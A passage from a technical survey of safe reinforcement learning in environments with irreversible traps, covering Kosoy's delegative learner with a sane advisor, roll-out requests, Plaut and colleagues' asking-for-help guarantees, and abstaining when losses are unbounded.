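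A simple method also gives a weak guarantee. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) notes that with M possible MDPs, the best policy without memory achieves at least 1/M of the Bayes-optimal value. An agent can reach this bound by picking the MDP with the largest product of probability and attainable value, then following the best policy for it. This product is at least 1/M of the sum of all such products, and no policy's average value can exceed that sum. The guarantee is 50% with two MDPs but only 0.1% with a thousand. Kosoy would like an algorithm whose guarantee comes close to the best that any efficient algorithm can offer.

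The difficulty of computing an optimal plan depends heavily on the number of hypotheses. In deterministic environments, an observation either rules out a hypothesis or leaves it in place. With ten hypotheses, at most 1,023 different sets of them could remain possible, so the agent can compute an optimal plan for every combination of state and set. With 50, there could be about 10¹⁵ sets.

Random environments are harder because beliefs can change by small amounts. *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that finding the optimal policy for a mixture of MDPs is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. Even storing a policy that depends on the whole history can take exponential memory.

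Bordais and Raskin show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best average probability of success, even with two environments. The required precision is part of the input, so the problem may be hard only when that precision is extremely fine. For a fixed number of environments, Raskin describes an approximation whose size grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Informative observations tend to make some hypothesis very unlikely, and the approximation then drops it. Dropping a hypothesis with probability η changes the achievable probability of success by at most η and leaves a smaller problem.

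Worst-case hardness also does not rule out success on ordinary problems. *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* (Brunskill, 2012) reports that the Bayes-optimal policy can be computed efficiently in many problems with a finite set of possible worlds. In Brunskill's experiments, this policy could perform substantially better than a leading algorithm of the time that did not use a prior in this way.

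Some methods approximate Bayes-optimal behavior only after an initial period. Kolter and Ng (2009) proved that a simple algorithm performs nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal policy after a polynomial number of steps. This result is strong when early mistakes are repairable. If the environment contains traps, the agent may enter one during those first steps, and a Bayes-optimal policy starting from inside the trap would do no better.

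The NP-hardness results do not settle whether P = NP, which remains an open question. If P = NP, an efficient algorithm could find the best route through the corridor, but it still could not determine which of the two buttons is safe, so Bayesian regret in the button problem would remain at 1/2.

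## The view that the learner should ask an advisor

A learner cannot work out which of two identical buttons is safe, however much computing power it has, but someone who has used the buttons before may know. Some researchers therefore let the learner ask an advisor (or "mentor", in some papers) for help. With a suitable advisor, regret can be sublinear even in environments with traps, and the share of steps on which the learner needs help tends to zero.

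The two-environment proof depended on the learner having the same experience in a-safe and b-safe until its first action. Suppose the learner can instead let an advisor who knows which action is fatal take that first action. The advisor plays a in a-safe and b in b-safe, so the learner's experience differs between the two environments before it has lost anything. The learner can then repeat the advisor's action.

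An advisor who picks the right action only 90% of the time is no better than the 90% reliable warning sign described earlier. Unlike with signs, the learner can't reduce the risk by consulting the advisor several times, because the advisor acts on the environment and the first wrong action is fatal.

A learner that can ask for help also needs a way to decide when to ask, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. If it asks at every step, it never does better than the advisor, and if it stops too early, it may have to face a trap without help.

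### What a sane advisor does

In delegative reinforcement learning, the setting of Kosoy's 2019 paper, at each step the learner either acts itself or delegates to an advisor. If it delegates, the advisor takes an action, which has the same effect as if the learner had taken it. The learner then sees the action and the new state. The advisor gives no explanations and can act only when the learner delegates.

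An advisor is ε-sane for an MDP if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that is a trap.
- With probability greater than ε, it takes an action that is optimal for an agent planning far enough ahead.

This allows the advisor to choose badly most of the time. If ε is 0.01, an advisor is sane even if they take the best action in only 2% of cases and otherwise waste time harmlessly. In a bandit problem, where no action is a trap, even an advisor who picks arms at random is sane if ε is small enough. A learner that always delegated to this advisor would lose a fixed share of the reward, unless all arms gave the same reward. So the learner has to find out for itself which of the safe actions are good.

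### How the learner decides when to delegate

The learner starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each specifies where every action leads and how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. The advisor must be ε-sane under every hypothesis, so a hypothesis that an action is a trap also implies that the advisor never takes it. The learner knows the reward of each state in advance.

For each hypothesis, the learner computes a best policy that uses only actions the advisor would take with probability above ε.

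1. At the start of each interval of L steps, it draws a hypothesis, as in posterior sampling.
2. At each step, it looks up the action that is best under the drawn hypothesis. If the advisor might take this action under every hypothesis still on the list, the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
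4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the drawn one, it spends the rest of the interval on any action that passes the test in step 2, and delegates when there is none.

The test in step 2 protects the learner as long as the true hypothesis is on the list. Under the true hypothesis, the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe.

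The learner doesn't have to delegate often, because the advisor's choice at each delegation is evidence about which hypothesis is true. When the learner delegates in step 2, the advisor takes the recommended action with probability above ε under the drawn hypothesis and never takes it under at least one other. Kosoy shows that each delegation reduces the learner's uncertainty by an amount of order ηε on average. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε).

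This argument needs the threshold η. Without it, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion could make the learner delegate again and again, even though ruling it out would teach the learner almost nothing. The threshold lets the learner accept the small risk instead.

In the two-environment example, a sane advisor always plays a in the first state under the hypothesis a-safe, and always plays b there under b-safe. Suppose the true environment is a-safe, but the learner draws b-safe, which recommends b. Under a-safe the advisor would never play b, so the learner delegates. The advisor plays a, which rules out b-safe, and from then on the learner plays a without help. If the learner had drawn a-safe, it would still have delegated, because under b-safe the advisor would never play a. Either way, the learner delegates once and has no regret.

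### How the learner can outperform its advisor

Suppose a machine has ten levers. One gives a reward of 1 every time, eight give nothing, and one permanently ends all reward. The advisor knows only which lever ends all reward, and picks at random among the other nine. It is sane for any ε below 1/9, but it would get a total reward of only about 111,000 in a million pulls if it operated the machine alone.

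The learner begins with 90 hypotheses, one for each combination of a fatal lever and a paying lever. Whichever hypothesis it draws, the recommended lever is fatal under another, so it delegates to the advisor. It keeps delegating until the advisor pulls the paying lever, which takes nine pulls on average. That lever then pays under all the remaining hypotheses, so the learner pulls it from then on. On average it loses eight units in a million pulls, compared with about 889,000 for the advisor alone.

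The learner does better than its advisor because it can use the advisor's choices to identify the safe levers and the rewards to identify the best of them. Plaut and colleagues note that the learner can exceed their guarantee, which is only that it will do nearly as well as its advisor.

An advisor also removes the computational difficulty of the 3-SAT corridor described earlier, which was to find a single sequence of turns that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A learner with a sane advisor only needs the best turns for each clause separately, and these are easy to find. If a wrong turn would lose the last chance to satisfy a clause still on the learner's list, the learner's test makes it delegate, and the advisor takes the turn that the true clause requires.

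### The theorem and its factors

Kosoy's theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list, that the advisor is ε-sane under every hypothesis, and that γ is close enough to 1 for the policies that are best in the long run to be optimal. The learner's normalized regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is then at most a constant times

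> ηN + t/L + √((1 − γ) · L · ln N / η) + (1 − γ) · L · ln N · (1/ε + A) / η²

Here A is the number of actions, and t measures the loss a nonfatal mistake can cause, averaged over the hypotheses. The four terms have different sources.

- ηN limits the probability that the learner discards the true hypothesis. After that, nothing protects it from traps.
- t/L is the cost of changing plans. Each interval can end in an inconvenient state for the next plan, which costs up to about t(1 − γ), and about 1/((1 − γ)L) intervals fall within the horizon.
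- The square root is the reward lost by following the best policies for wrong hypotheses. These losses are limited because they come with information. If the rewards would be the same whichever hypothesis were true, the learner would learn nothing from them, but its policy would also be optimal.
- The last term is the cost of delegating. The proof treats an interval with a delegation as if it could lose all its reward. This is pessimistic, since the advisor's action may be perfectly good.

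A smaller η makes it less likely that the learner discards the truth, but requires more delegations. Longer intervals mean fewer changes of plan but more time spent on a wrong one. If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and L grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate. For γ close enough to 1, the regret in each of the N environments is then at most a constant times

> (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

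The table shows how sensitive this bound is to each factor.

| Change | Effect on the bound | Horizon needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many hypotheses | more than 2.8 times as large | more than 64 times as long |
| ε half as large | at most 1.19 times as large | at most twice as long |
| Twice as many actions | at most 1.19 times as large | at most twice as long |
| Nonfatal mistakes twice as costly | at most 1.19 times as large | at most twice as long |

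An advisor who seldom makes the best choice therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly, but having many hypotheses weakens it severely. The bound grows roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. One factor of N comes from converting an average over the prior into a guarantee for each environment, as in the previous section. Twenty independent yes-or-no questions about the environment give about a million hypotheses. The horizon would then have to exceed 10³⁶ steps before the bound guaranteed anything, even ignoring the bound's other factors.

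Plaut and colleagues describe the bound as growing linearly with the number of states. The number of states does not appear in the bound's formula, but it can affect how harmful nonfatal mistakes are and how many hypotheses are needed. Kosoy left bounds in terms of states and actions for future work.

Actual regret can be far below the formula's upper bound. In the lever example, the learner loses only eight units, but the bound (ignoring the constant) guarantees nothing unless the horizon exceeds about 10¹⁴ steps.

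The number of delegations grows at most as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), except with a probability that tends to zero. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, this limit becomes ten times as high, so the limit on delegations as a share of all steps falls by a factor of a thousand. Again, the limit can be loose. With η at 1%, the proof allows about 13,000 delegations in the lever example, where the learner needs nine on average.

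The learner has to know the horizon, because η and L depend on γ. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of the work, also covers countably infinite lists of hypotheses. Regret still tends to zero for each hypothesis, by the argument about finite subsets given earlier, but no single rate holds for the whole list.

### What happens if the advisor is almost sane

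The theorem assumes an advisor who never enters a trap, and even a small error rate can undermine it. If the advisor makes a fatal mistake in one of every thousand delegations, a learner that delegates 100 times has a 9.5% chance of ruin. A longer horizon may require more delegations, which would raise this risk.

The learner may also copy the mistake, because its test permits any action that the advisor might take, however rarely. Suppose that, under the true hypothesis, the advisor pulls the fatal lever by accident once in a thousand times. Pulling the lever then passes the test under that hypothesis. If it also passes under the other hypotheses, the learner will pull the lever as soon as it draws a hypothesis that recommends doing so.

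The list of hypotheses is another demanding assumption. Plaut and colleagues observe that Bayesian methods need a prior that contains the true environment, or a close approximation, and a feasible way to update it. A finite list makes updating feasible but is unrealistic for many problems. In Kosoy's setting, the true hypothesis must also describe the advisor correctly, including the probability of each action, and most people could not describe their own behavior that way.

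The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, acknowledged in *New paper* (2019) that the models make many unrealistic simplifying assumptions, but reported that Kosoy thinks they capture some of the most essential features of learning with a human in the loop. One of these assumptions is that the advisor can already avoid every trap, so the standard theorem doesn't cover a learner that prevents disasters its advisor could not have prevented. MIRI mentions a variant that does, which Kosoy left out of the paper.

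### Requesting roll-outs

A learner could ask to see what would happen instead of asking someone who already knows what is safe. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, the learner requests a roll-out, or trial run, of a policy it specifies. According to Plaut and colleagues, the roll-out starts from the learner's current state. A good simulator, or perhaps a disposable copy of the machine, could provide one.

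In the two-environment example, the learner could request a short roll-out of action a from the starting state. If the reward stops, the environment is b-safe, and if it continues, the environment is a-safe. The learner loses nothing in either case, because any damage happens only in the roll-out.

An action that is fatal only some of the time takes more trials to detect. If it ends all reward with probability 1%, about 1,375 trials reduce the chance of missing the danger to less than one in a million. Doubling the horizon to two million steps would require halving that chance, which takes only about 69 more trials, so the number of requests can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the horizon.

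Maillard and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form for a large class of finite multichain MDPs. Over T steps, their algorithm's "active regret", the regret of a learner that can request information as it goes, is of order √T. The roll-outs it requests contain only on the order of log T transitions in total. Ignoring constants, the regret over a million steps is 1,000, and the roll-outs contain 14 transitions. For a horizon of the same length, Kosoy's rates give a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations.

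However, both the regret and the number of roll-outs depend on a parameter, γ\*, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a rough measure of how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both grow linearly with T. The guarantee is therefore weakest where traps are most harmful. Kosoy's bound has no corresponding factor, because t measures only the loss from nonfatal mistakes and the advisor keeps the learner out of traps however bad they are.

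The results also assume different kinds of help. Maillard and colleagues' algorithm doesn't use Bayesian inference, so it doesn't require a list of hypotheses, and nobody has to know beforehand which actions are dangerous. But someone must be able to try a possibly fatal policy without suffering the consequences, and the trial must be realistic. In surgery, a trial on a model of the patient is only as informative as the model, while a surgeon who has seen the operation go wrong could serve as an advisor.

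The grid-world experiments mentioned earlier provide limited evidence on this point, because Maillard and colleagues compared the new algorithm with standard ones that cannot request outside information. The results show that roll-outs help when mistakes are irreversible, but they do not show how the new algorithm would compare with one that uses another form of help.

### When a sane advisor reveals nothing in time

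Both guarantees assume a finite number of states. Plaut and colleagues point out that, given enough time, such a learner can ask for help in every state. Learning in infinite state spaces requires other assumptions about the environment or the advisor, and Kosoy's counterexample shows that a sane advisor is not enough in general.

The learner has three actions, a, b and c. Action c is a commitment, after which further choices have no effect. Before committing, the learner earns nothing from a or b, but the environment counts how often it chooses each. If the learner commits after n steps, it can earn a reward at each of the next n steps and nothing after that. The chance of a reward at each of those steps is the share of a among the learner's earlier choices in one environment, and the share of b in the other.

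Suppose the run lasts a million steps and a is the right action. The best policy plays a for 500,000 steps, commits, and earns 1 at each of the remaining 500,000 steps. Each time the learner plays b instead of a during the first half, it loses one unit of reward, or 1/500,000 of the total, so no single choice between a and b is a trap.

A sane advisor can therefore toss a coin between a and b at every step until it is time to commit. The advisor takes the optimal action half the time and never takes one that loses much value on its own. For general environments, we could make this precise by requiring the probability of an action to fall exponentially with the value it loses. The advisor would still satisfy this requirement, because the loss from one wrong toss tends to zero as the horizon grows.

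Before the midpoint, the advisor has no reason to commit in either environment, and it chooses at random with the same probabilities in both. Delegating therefore gives the learner no information about which environment it is in, and there are no rewards to learn from.

After the midpoint, the advisor might reveal something about which action is right. For example, if the learner has played only a so far, an advisor who knows that b is right would not commit yet. But this information comes too late to make up the loss. If a is right, a learner that has played only a commits at once and earns the full 500,000. If b is right, it does best to play b for about 207,000 steps and then commit, which earns only about 86,000 in the remaining time.

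The regrets in the two environments then sum to about 414,000. No other way of dividing the first half between a and b gives a smaller sum, even if the learner discovers at the midpoint which environment it is in. So every learner loses at least about 207,000 of the attainable 500,000 units in one of the environments. The same fraction applies to longer runs, so regret grows linearly and the pair is not learnable.

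Small losses cannot build up in this way in a fixed finite MDP. Actions that are not traps leave the long-run value the agent can still obtain unchanged on average, however many it takes. In the counterexample, the environment's state includes a count of the agent's choices, so the number of states grows with the horizon, and half a million individually harmless choices can add up to an irreversible loss.

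A stronger advisor could solve the problem, for example one that never takes actions that cause small losses far in the future. It would then never play the wrong action, so a single delegation would reveal the right one. But the advisor would have to foresee even slight effects half a million steps ahead, and Kosoy suspects this requirement might be too strict.

Another possibility is to use an assumption from an earlier version of the theory. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that this version required the optimal action to be the advisor's most likely choice. Suppose the advisor plays the right action 60% of the time and the wrong one 40% of the time. The learner can delegate until one action is 35 ahead, which takes about 175 steps on average. The odds that the leading action is the right one are then more than a million to one. The advisor plays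 the wrong action in about 70 of those steps, so the learner loses about 70 units out of 500,000. It would lose about 200,000 if it continued to rely on the advisor until the midpoint.

This advisor can still make many mistakes, but has to know more than a sane one. Someone who can recognize disasters may have no idea which of two harmless-looking actions will turn out better in the distant future. The stronger condition requires the advisor to favor the better action in every situation, even when the difference is too small or too distant for anyone to have observed.

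## Asking for help in situations never seen before

A learner that asks for help the first time it meets each state would ask at practically every step, because real situations almost never recur exactly. A machine with ten sensors, each with 100 possible readings, has 10²⁰ possible states. To become self-sufficient, the learner has to apply advice about one state to others, which is risky when a mistake can be fatal.

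Two papers deal with this problem. The first, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, which Plaut and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, covers only safety. It leaves open whether, when actions are irreversible, a learner can also collect nearly as much reward as its advisor while asking for help on a vanishing share of steps. The second, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, also by Plaut and colleagues, proves that it can, even with infinitely many states. It first appeared in February 2025 as *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2026.

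### Why the total risk must vanish

In the first paper, the learner observes a situation at each step and then either acts or asks the advisor, who shows what they would do. The advisor follows a fixed policy, which need not be optimal. Each action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe (any irreparable harm), given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality we observe only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was.

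Plaut and colleagues define regret as the logarithm of the advisor's product minus the logarithm of the learner's. With a regret of 0.01, the learner's chance of survival is e^(−0.01) times the advisor's, or about 99% of it. They also consider a version that adds up the extra risk at each step. We can call either version catastrophe regret.

Sublinear regret is too weak a goal for this purpose. The table shows a learner's chance of survival if its advisor is perfectly safe.

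| Risk at each step | Total risk over T steps | Survival over a million steps | Survival over 10¹² steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T^(−1/2) | T^(1/2) | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1/T | 1 | 37% | 37% |
| T^(−4/3) | T^(−1/3) | 99% | 99.99% |

The average risk per step tends to zero in every row, but the chance of survival tends to 100% only in the last one. For survival to become almost certain, the total risk must tend to zero too.

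The total can be smaller for a learner that plans for a longer run, because it can be more cautious from the first step. The total still can't shrink during a run if the advisor is perfectly safe.

### Using advice about similar situations

The learner can reuse advice because of an assumption called local generalization. Let m(s) be the advisor's action in situation s, and let μ(s, a) be the payoff of action a there. Then for any two situations s and s′,

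> |μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × distance between s and s′

where L is a constant. Suppose a doctor advises an AI system to ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, and L is 0.1 per millimeter. If the system treats a 3.1 mm spot in the same way, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.01 lower than if it had asked again.

The assumption allows the advisor to act differently in similar situations, as long as copying the wrong action does little harm. If the advisor's action in one situation would certainly be fatal in another where the right action is safe, the two situations must be at least 1/L apart (10 mm in the example). A sudden jump in risk at 3 mm would violate this condition if size were the only measurement. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place spots just below and just above that threshold far apart, because they are not really similar.

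The learner doesn't need to know L, or even have such a description. It only has to be able to measure how far the present situation is from certain earlier ones.

Local generalization also follows from a more familiar condition. Suppose the advisor always takes the safest action, and the payoff of any fixed action changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. Then, in state s, the action that is best in s′ is worse than the best action by at most 2L times the distance between s and s′. One L accounts for the change in the first action's payoff between the two states, and the other for the change in the second's.

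### Two ways to fail

Without local generalization, safety is impossible even if the advisor's policy is very simple. Suppose each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and we divide this range into 100,000 equal sections. The advisor takes action 1 in one secret section and action 0 everywhere else, and any other choice is fatal.

In a million steps, a learner that asks 10,000 times can ask about at most a tenth of the sections. About ten situations fall in the secret section, but with probability at least 90%, the learner never asks about any of them. If it then plays 0 in every section it has not asked about, it dies in the secret one. If it tries 1 in any of those sections, it almost certainly dies there instead. So its chance of survival is about 10% at most. Plaut and colleagues prove that in such problems, the worst-case catastrophe regret of any learner with sublinear queries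 grows without limit.

Local generalization is also not enough if the advisor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose each of the 100,000 sections has its own safe action, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. If L is 1, a wrong choice adds an average risk of 1 in 400,000, which is small enough to satisfy the assumption.

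Asking in one section gives no information about the others. With 10,000 queries, the learner has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and it makes about 450,000 wrong choices in a million steps. Its total added risk is about 1.1, so its chance of surviving is about one third.

A longer run lowers the learner's chance of survival, even if the learner makes more queries. With 10¹² steps, 100 million queries and 10 billion sections, that chance is about four in a million. Worst-case regret is at least of order L√(T/Q), where Q is the number of queries. If Q grows more slowly than T, this bound tends to infinity. So in the worst case, even an advisor who never causes a catastrophe cannot keep the learner safe unless the learner keeps asking for help on a fixed share of steps.

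### When the advisor's policy is simple enough

A simple policy combined with local generalization can be enough. Suppose an advisor takes action 1 when a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold the learner doesn't know, and action 0 otherwise. For a run of a million steps, an algorithm by Plaut and colleagues could divide the range into about 31,600 intervals.

The learner asks on its first visit to an interval and copies the answer on later visits. Once it has spent about 32 steps in the same interval, it cuts the interval in half and asks again in each half.

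Copying can be wrong only in the interval that contains the threshold. If L is 1, each mistake there adds a risk of at most 1/31,600, so 32 mistakes add at most about 0.001. Each later interval is half as long as the one before it, so mistakes add at most about 0.0005 in the next interval, 0.00025 in the one after that, and so on. The total added risk is at most about 0.002, and the learner asks for help at most about 95,000 times.

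This works even if an adversary chooses the situations. By contrast, in ordinary online learning, where the learner predicts an answer at each step and every mistake counts equally, an adversary can make thresholds unlearnable by always picking the middle of the range where the threshold could still lie and declaring the learner's answer wrong. In the safety problem, this adversary would have to choose situations ever closer to the threshold, where mistakes do less and less harm.

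Plaut and colleagues' main safety theorem covers two broader cases, both of which are learnable in the ordinary sense.

- The class of possible advisor policies has finite Littlestone dimension. This is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner, even though some policy in the class is always right.
- The class has finite VC dimension, and the situations are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations in which the policies can produce every combination of two actions. It is 1 for thresholds, because no threshold gives action 1 for the smaller of two numbers and 0 for the larger. The second condition is that no region receives more than 1/σ times its share under some fixed distribution, such as a uniform one.

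In both cases, catastrophe regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help tend to zero as the run gets longer. The first paper leaves open whether finite VC dimension is always enough when an adversary chooses every situation exactly.

### Limiting the number of mistakes

The second paper proves a guarantee about reward through three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The first reduction starts with methods that receive the correct action after every step.

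One such method gives a weight to each policy on a finite list and picks its action by a weighted random vote. After each step, if a policy was wrong, the method divides that policy's weight by e (about 2.72). If the advisor's policy is one of N on the list, the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.58 ln N, which is about 11 for a thousand policies.

To reduce the number of queries, the learner asks at random steps and updates the weights only when it has asked. If it makes k queries on average in T steps, and the original method makes at most R(k) mistakes in k steps, the new bound on mistakes is (T/k)·R(k). With a thousand policies, a million steps and about 31,600 random queries, the bound is about 350 mistakes.

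Plaut and colleagues assume that the advisor's policy is in the policy class. Without this assumption, typical bounds grow roughly as √T, which they say is too weak for their final result.

### The familiarity test

The second reduction limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The learner uses the method just described to propose actions, but checks each proposal before acting on it.

1. It looks through the earlier situations in which this test made it ask, and keeps those in which the advisor took the proposed action.
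2. If the nearest of these is within a distance r, it takes the proposed action.
3. Otherwise, it asks the advisor, takes the advisor's action, and adds the situation to its record.

The learner ignores situations in which the advisor did something other than the proposed action, however similar those situations are, because they give no reason to trust the proposal. If a proposal passes the test but is wrong, local generalization limits the added risk to L·r. Catastrophe regret is therefore at most L·r times the number of mistakes.

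Suppose there are two actions, situations are numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1 and r is 0.0001. With at most 350 mistakes, the total added risk is at most 0.035.

The test adds queries, but not many in this example. Sometimes it makes the learner ask even though the proposal was right. Each such situation must be more than r away from all earlier ones with the same action, so there can be at most about 10,000 of them per action. Adding the random queries and at most 350 queries for wrong proposals gives an upper limit of about 52,000 queries in a million steps.

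In n dimensions, the number of situations that can be more than r apart grows roughly as (1/r)ⁿ. For r = 0.1, this is 10 in one dimension and 10 billion in ten dimensions.

### From safety to reward

The third reduction applies the same learner to an MDP, in which actions affect later states. Regret is now the advisor's expected total reward minus the learner's, when both start from the same state and each lives with the consequences of their own actions. Plaut and colleagues split it into two parts:

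> State-based regret = reward of the advisor's actions in the advisor's states − reward of the advisor's actions in the learner's states
>
> Action-based regret = reward of the advisor's actions in the learner's states − reward of the learner's actions in the learner's states

In the earlier example, a learner plays b at the first of a million steps in a-safe and loses 999,999 compared with an advisor who always plays a. All of that loss is state-based. Regret on the states visited, one of the standards in that example, corresponds only to the action-based part of a loss.

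Action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes, since no mistake immediately loses more than 1 unit of reward. In the example, this bound is 350.

To limit state-based regret, Plaut and colleagues reuse the safety guarantee but redefine the payoffs. They choose any set of states for each step and define the payoff as the probability that the next state is in that set. Local generalization now means that copying advice from another state changes this probability by at most L times the distance between the two states. Because the learner never sees payoffs, its behavior doesn't depend on them, so the same bound holds for every choice of sets.

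Let C be this bound on catastrophe regret. The proof shows that at any step, the learner's probability of being in a given set of states is at most C below the advisor's. For example, if the advisor is certain to be in a good region, the learner is there with probability at least 1 − C. The difference in states therefore reduces the learner's reward by at most C per step, or C·T in total.

With C = 0.035, regret over a million steps is at most about 35,000, or 3.5% of the greatest possible reward. If C were 1, the bound would guarantee nothing. Sublinear regret therefore requires the learner's total catastrophe regret to vanish.

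Avoiding traps is not enough to earn a high reward, as shown earlier. The argument works here because the guarantee covers every suitable payoff function, including those for which missing a good opportunity is a catastrophe.

### The final theorem

For a run of T steps in n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues set r to T^(−1/(n+1)) and the average number of random queries to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Both regret and the total number of queries then grow roughly as

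> T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both tend to zero, including in multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee. The table gives the rates for a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions n | Familiarity distance r | Mistakes | Total catastrophe regret | Queries, and also regret |
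|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 2 | 0.53 | 530,000 |

The regret bound also includes the omitted factor L(d log T + 1/σ), where d is the VC dimension and σ measures how spread out the states are. With L = d = 1, the logarithm alone raises the figure for one dimension from 32,000 to about 440,000. Even without this factor, average regret reaches 1% only after 10⁸ steps in one dimension and 10⁴⁴ in ten.

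The first paper gave different rates for safety alone. In one dimension, they work out to about 100,000 queries and a catastrophe regret of 0.01 over a million steps. The second paper's learner asks about a third as often but takes roughly three times the risk.

Progress is slow in high dimensions because similar situations become rare as the number of dimensions grows, so the learner needs advice in many more places. Traps are not the cause. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) had the same exponent in a regret bound for infinite environments in which every mistake is recoverable.

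The learner also has to know the length of the run. Plaut and colleagues state that the doubling trick, which restarts the learner with each run twice as long as the last, removes this requirement, but it doesn't preserve a vanishing risk of catastrophe. Suppose each run adds a risk of T^(−1/4), the rate for one dimension, where T is the run's length. If the first run lasts a million steps, the risks add up to about 0.2. Starting with 10¹² steps lowers the sum to about 0.006, but no fixed starting length makes it tend to zero. If a catastrophe ends all reward, even a small fixed risk of one makes regret linear.

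### The advisor sets the standard

The regret bounds for UCRL2 and Kosoy's learner are relative to the best possible policy. Plaut and colleagues instead compare their learner with its advisor. If the advisor always pulls a harmless lever that gives no reward, a learner that copies the advisor has no regret, even if another lever gives a reward of 1 every time. Their learner does not use rewards, so it cannot discover the better lever. Kosoy's learner can find the best action because a sane advisor, in Kosoy's sense, must sometimes take it.

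In exchange, Plaut and colleagues don't require an advisor who never enters a trap. If the advisor has a 2% chance of reaching a fatal state during the run, the learner's chance is at most 2% plus its catastrophe regret. In the first paper, Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have an advisor who is almost always safe, and that it may be best to avoid applications where no such person exists.

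Their learner also needs no prior over environments, but it must know a class of policies that contains the advisor's. Plaut and colleagues call this a standard but limiting assumption. They also assume that the learner can fully observe the state, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where two patients look identical to the learner but differ in a way only the doctor can see.

### What stands in the way of practical use

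Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because of the computation it requires. When the policy class is infinite, the algorithm replaces it with a finite list of up to (41T)^d policies, where T is the number of steps and d is the VC dimension. For a million steps, this is 41 million policies if d is 1 and about 10³⁸ if d is 5. Other methods might avoid creating the list explicitly, but Plaut and colleagues leave this for future work.

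A more basic problem with the familiarity test is that the proof assumes the learner measures distances perfectly. A learner that mistakes a new danger for a familiar situation will act without asking for help. Plaut and colleagues compare this assumption to having a perfect detector for inputs unlike those seen before, and building one remains a major open problem. Existing detectors may also measure a kind of similarity for which local generalization fails, so that two situations look alike even though the same action is safe in one and fatal in the other.

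In a separate research agenda, Plaut notes that researchers have widely studied how to detect such changes in standard tasks like image classification, but have studied this less for agents, which Plaut considers the greatest source of safety risks.

The learner currently learns only from its queries, so it has to cover the whole space by asking. An initial set of examples could considerably reduce the number of queries. Plaut and colleagues would also like the learner to learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as a person may become more careful about food after serious food poisoning. This could help a learner that has no advisor.

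## The view that the learner should keep to what is known to be safe

Some researchers argue that a learner that already has some safe behavior should depart from it only where the evidence shows that the harm would be limited. For example, a delivery drone that has flown only in light wind can stay in its depot during a storm. It earns nothing that day, but it needs no advisor, because staying inside is already known to be safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* showed that some learners must keep trying dangerous plans. A blog post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, is stricter: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." It recommends leaving exploration to a person or another trusted entity.

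### Abstaining when losses have no lower bound

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider a learner with no advisor. They argue that giving every deployed AI system a human supervisor may become impractical, and that a system may have to act safely before help arrives. In each round, the learner sees an input, such as the day's weather, and has two options.

- If it abstains, its reward is 0, and it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.
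- If it commits, it follows a policy that it already has. The reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and the learner observes it with some random noise.

In an ordinary bandit problem, rewards have a lower bound, so the learner can make up for any single bad pull. Here, one commitment can lose more than the learner can earn in the rest of the run.

Each input is a point in n-dimensional space. The origin represents fully familiar conditions, in which committing earns a positive reward, and distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar an input is. Under the Lipschitz condition, the rewards for committing at two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. If L is 1, committing at distance 5 therefore loses less than 5 units. The condition resembles the local generalization that Plaut and colleagues assume, but it concerns rewards instead of an advisor's answers.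 The inputs are independent draws from a distribution the learner doesn't know.

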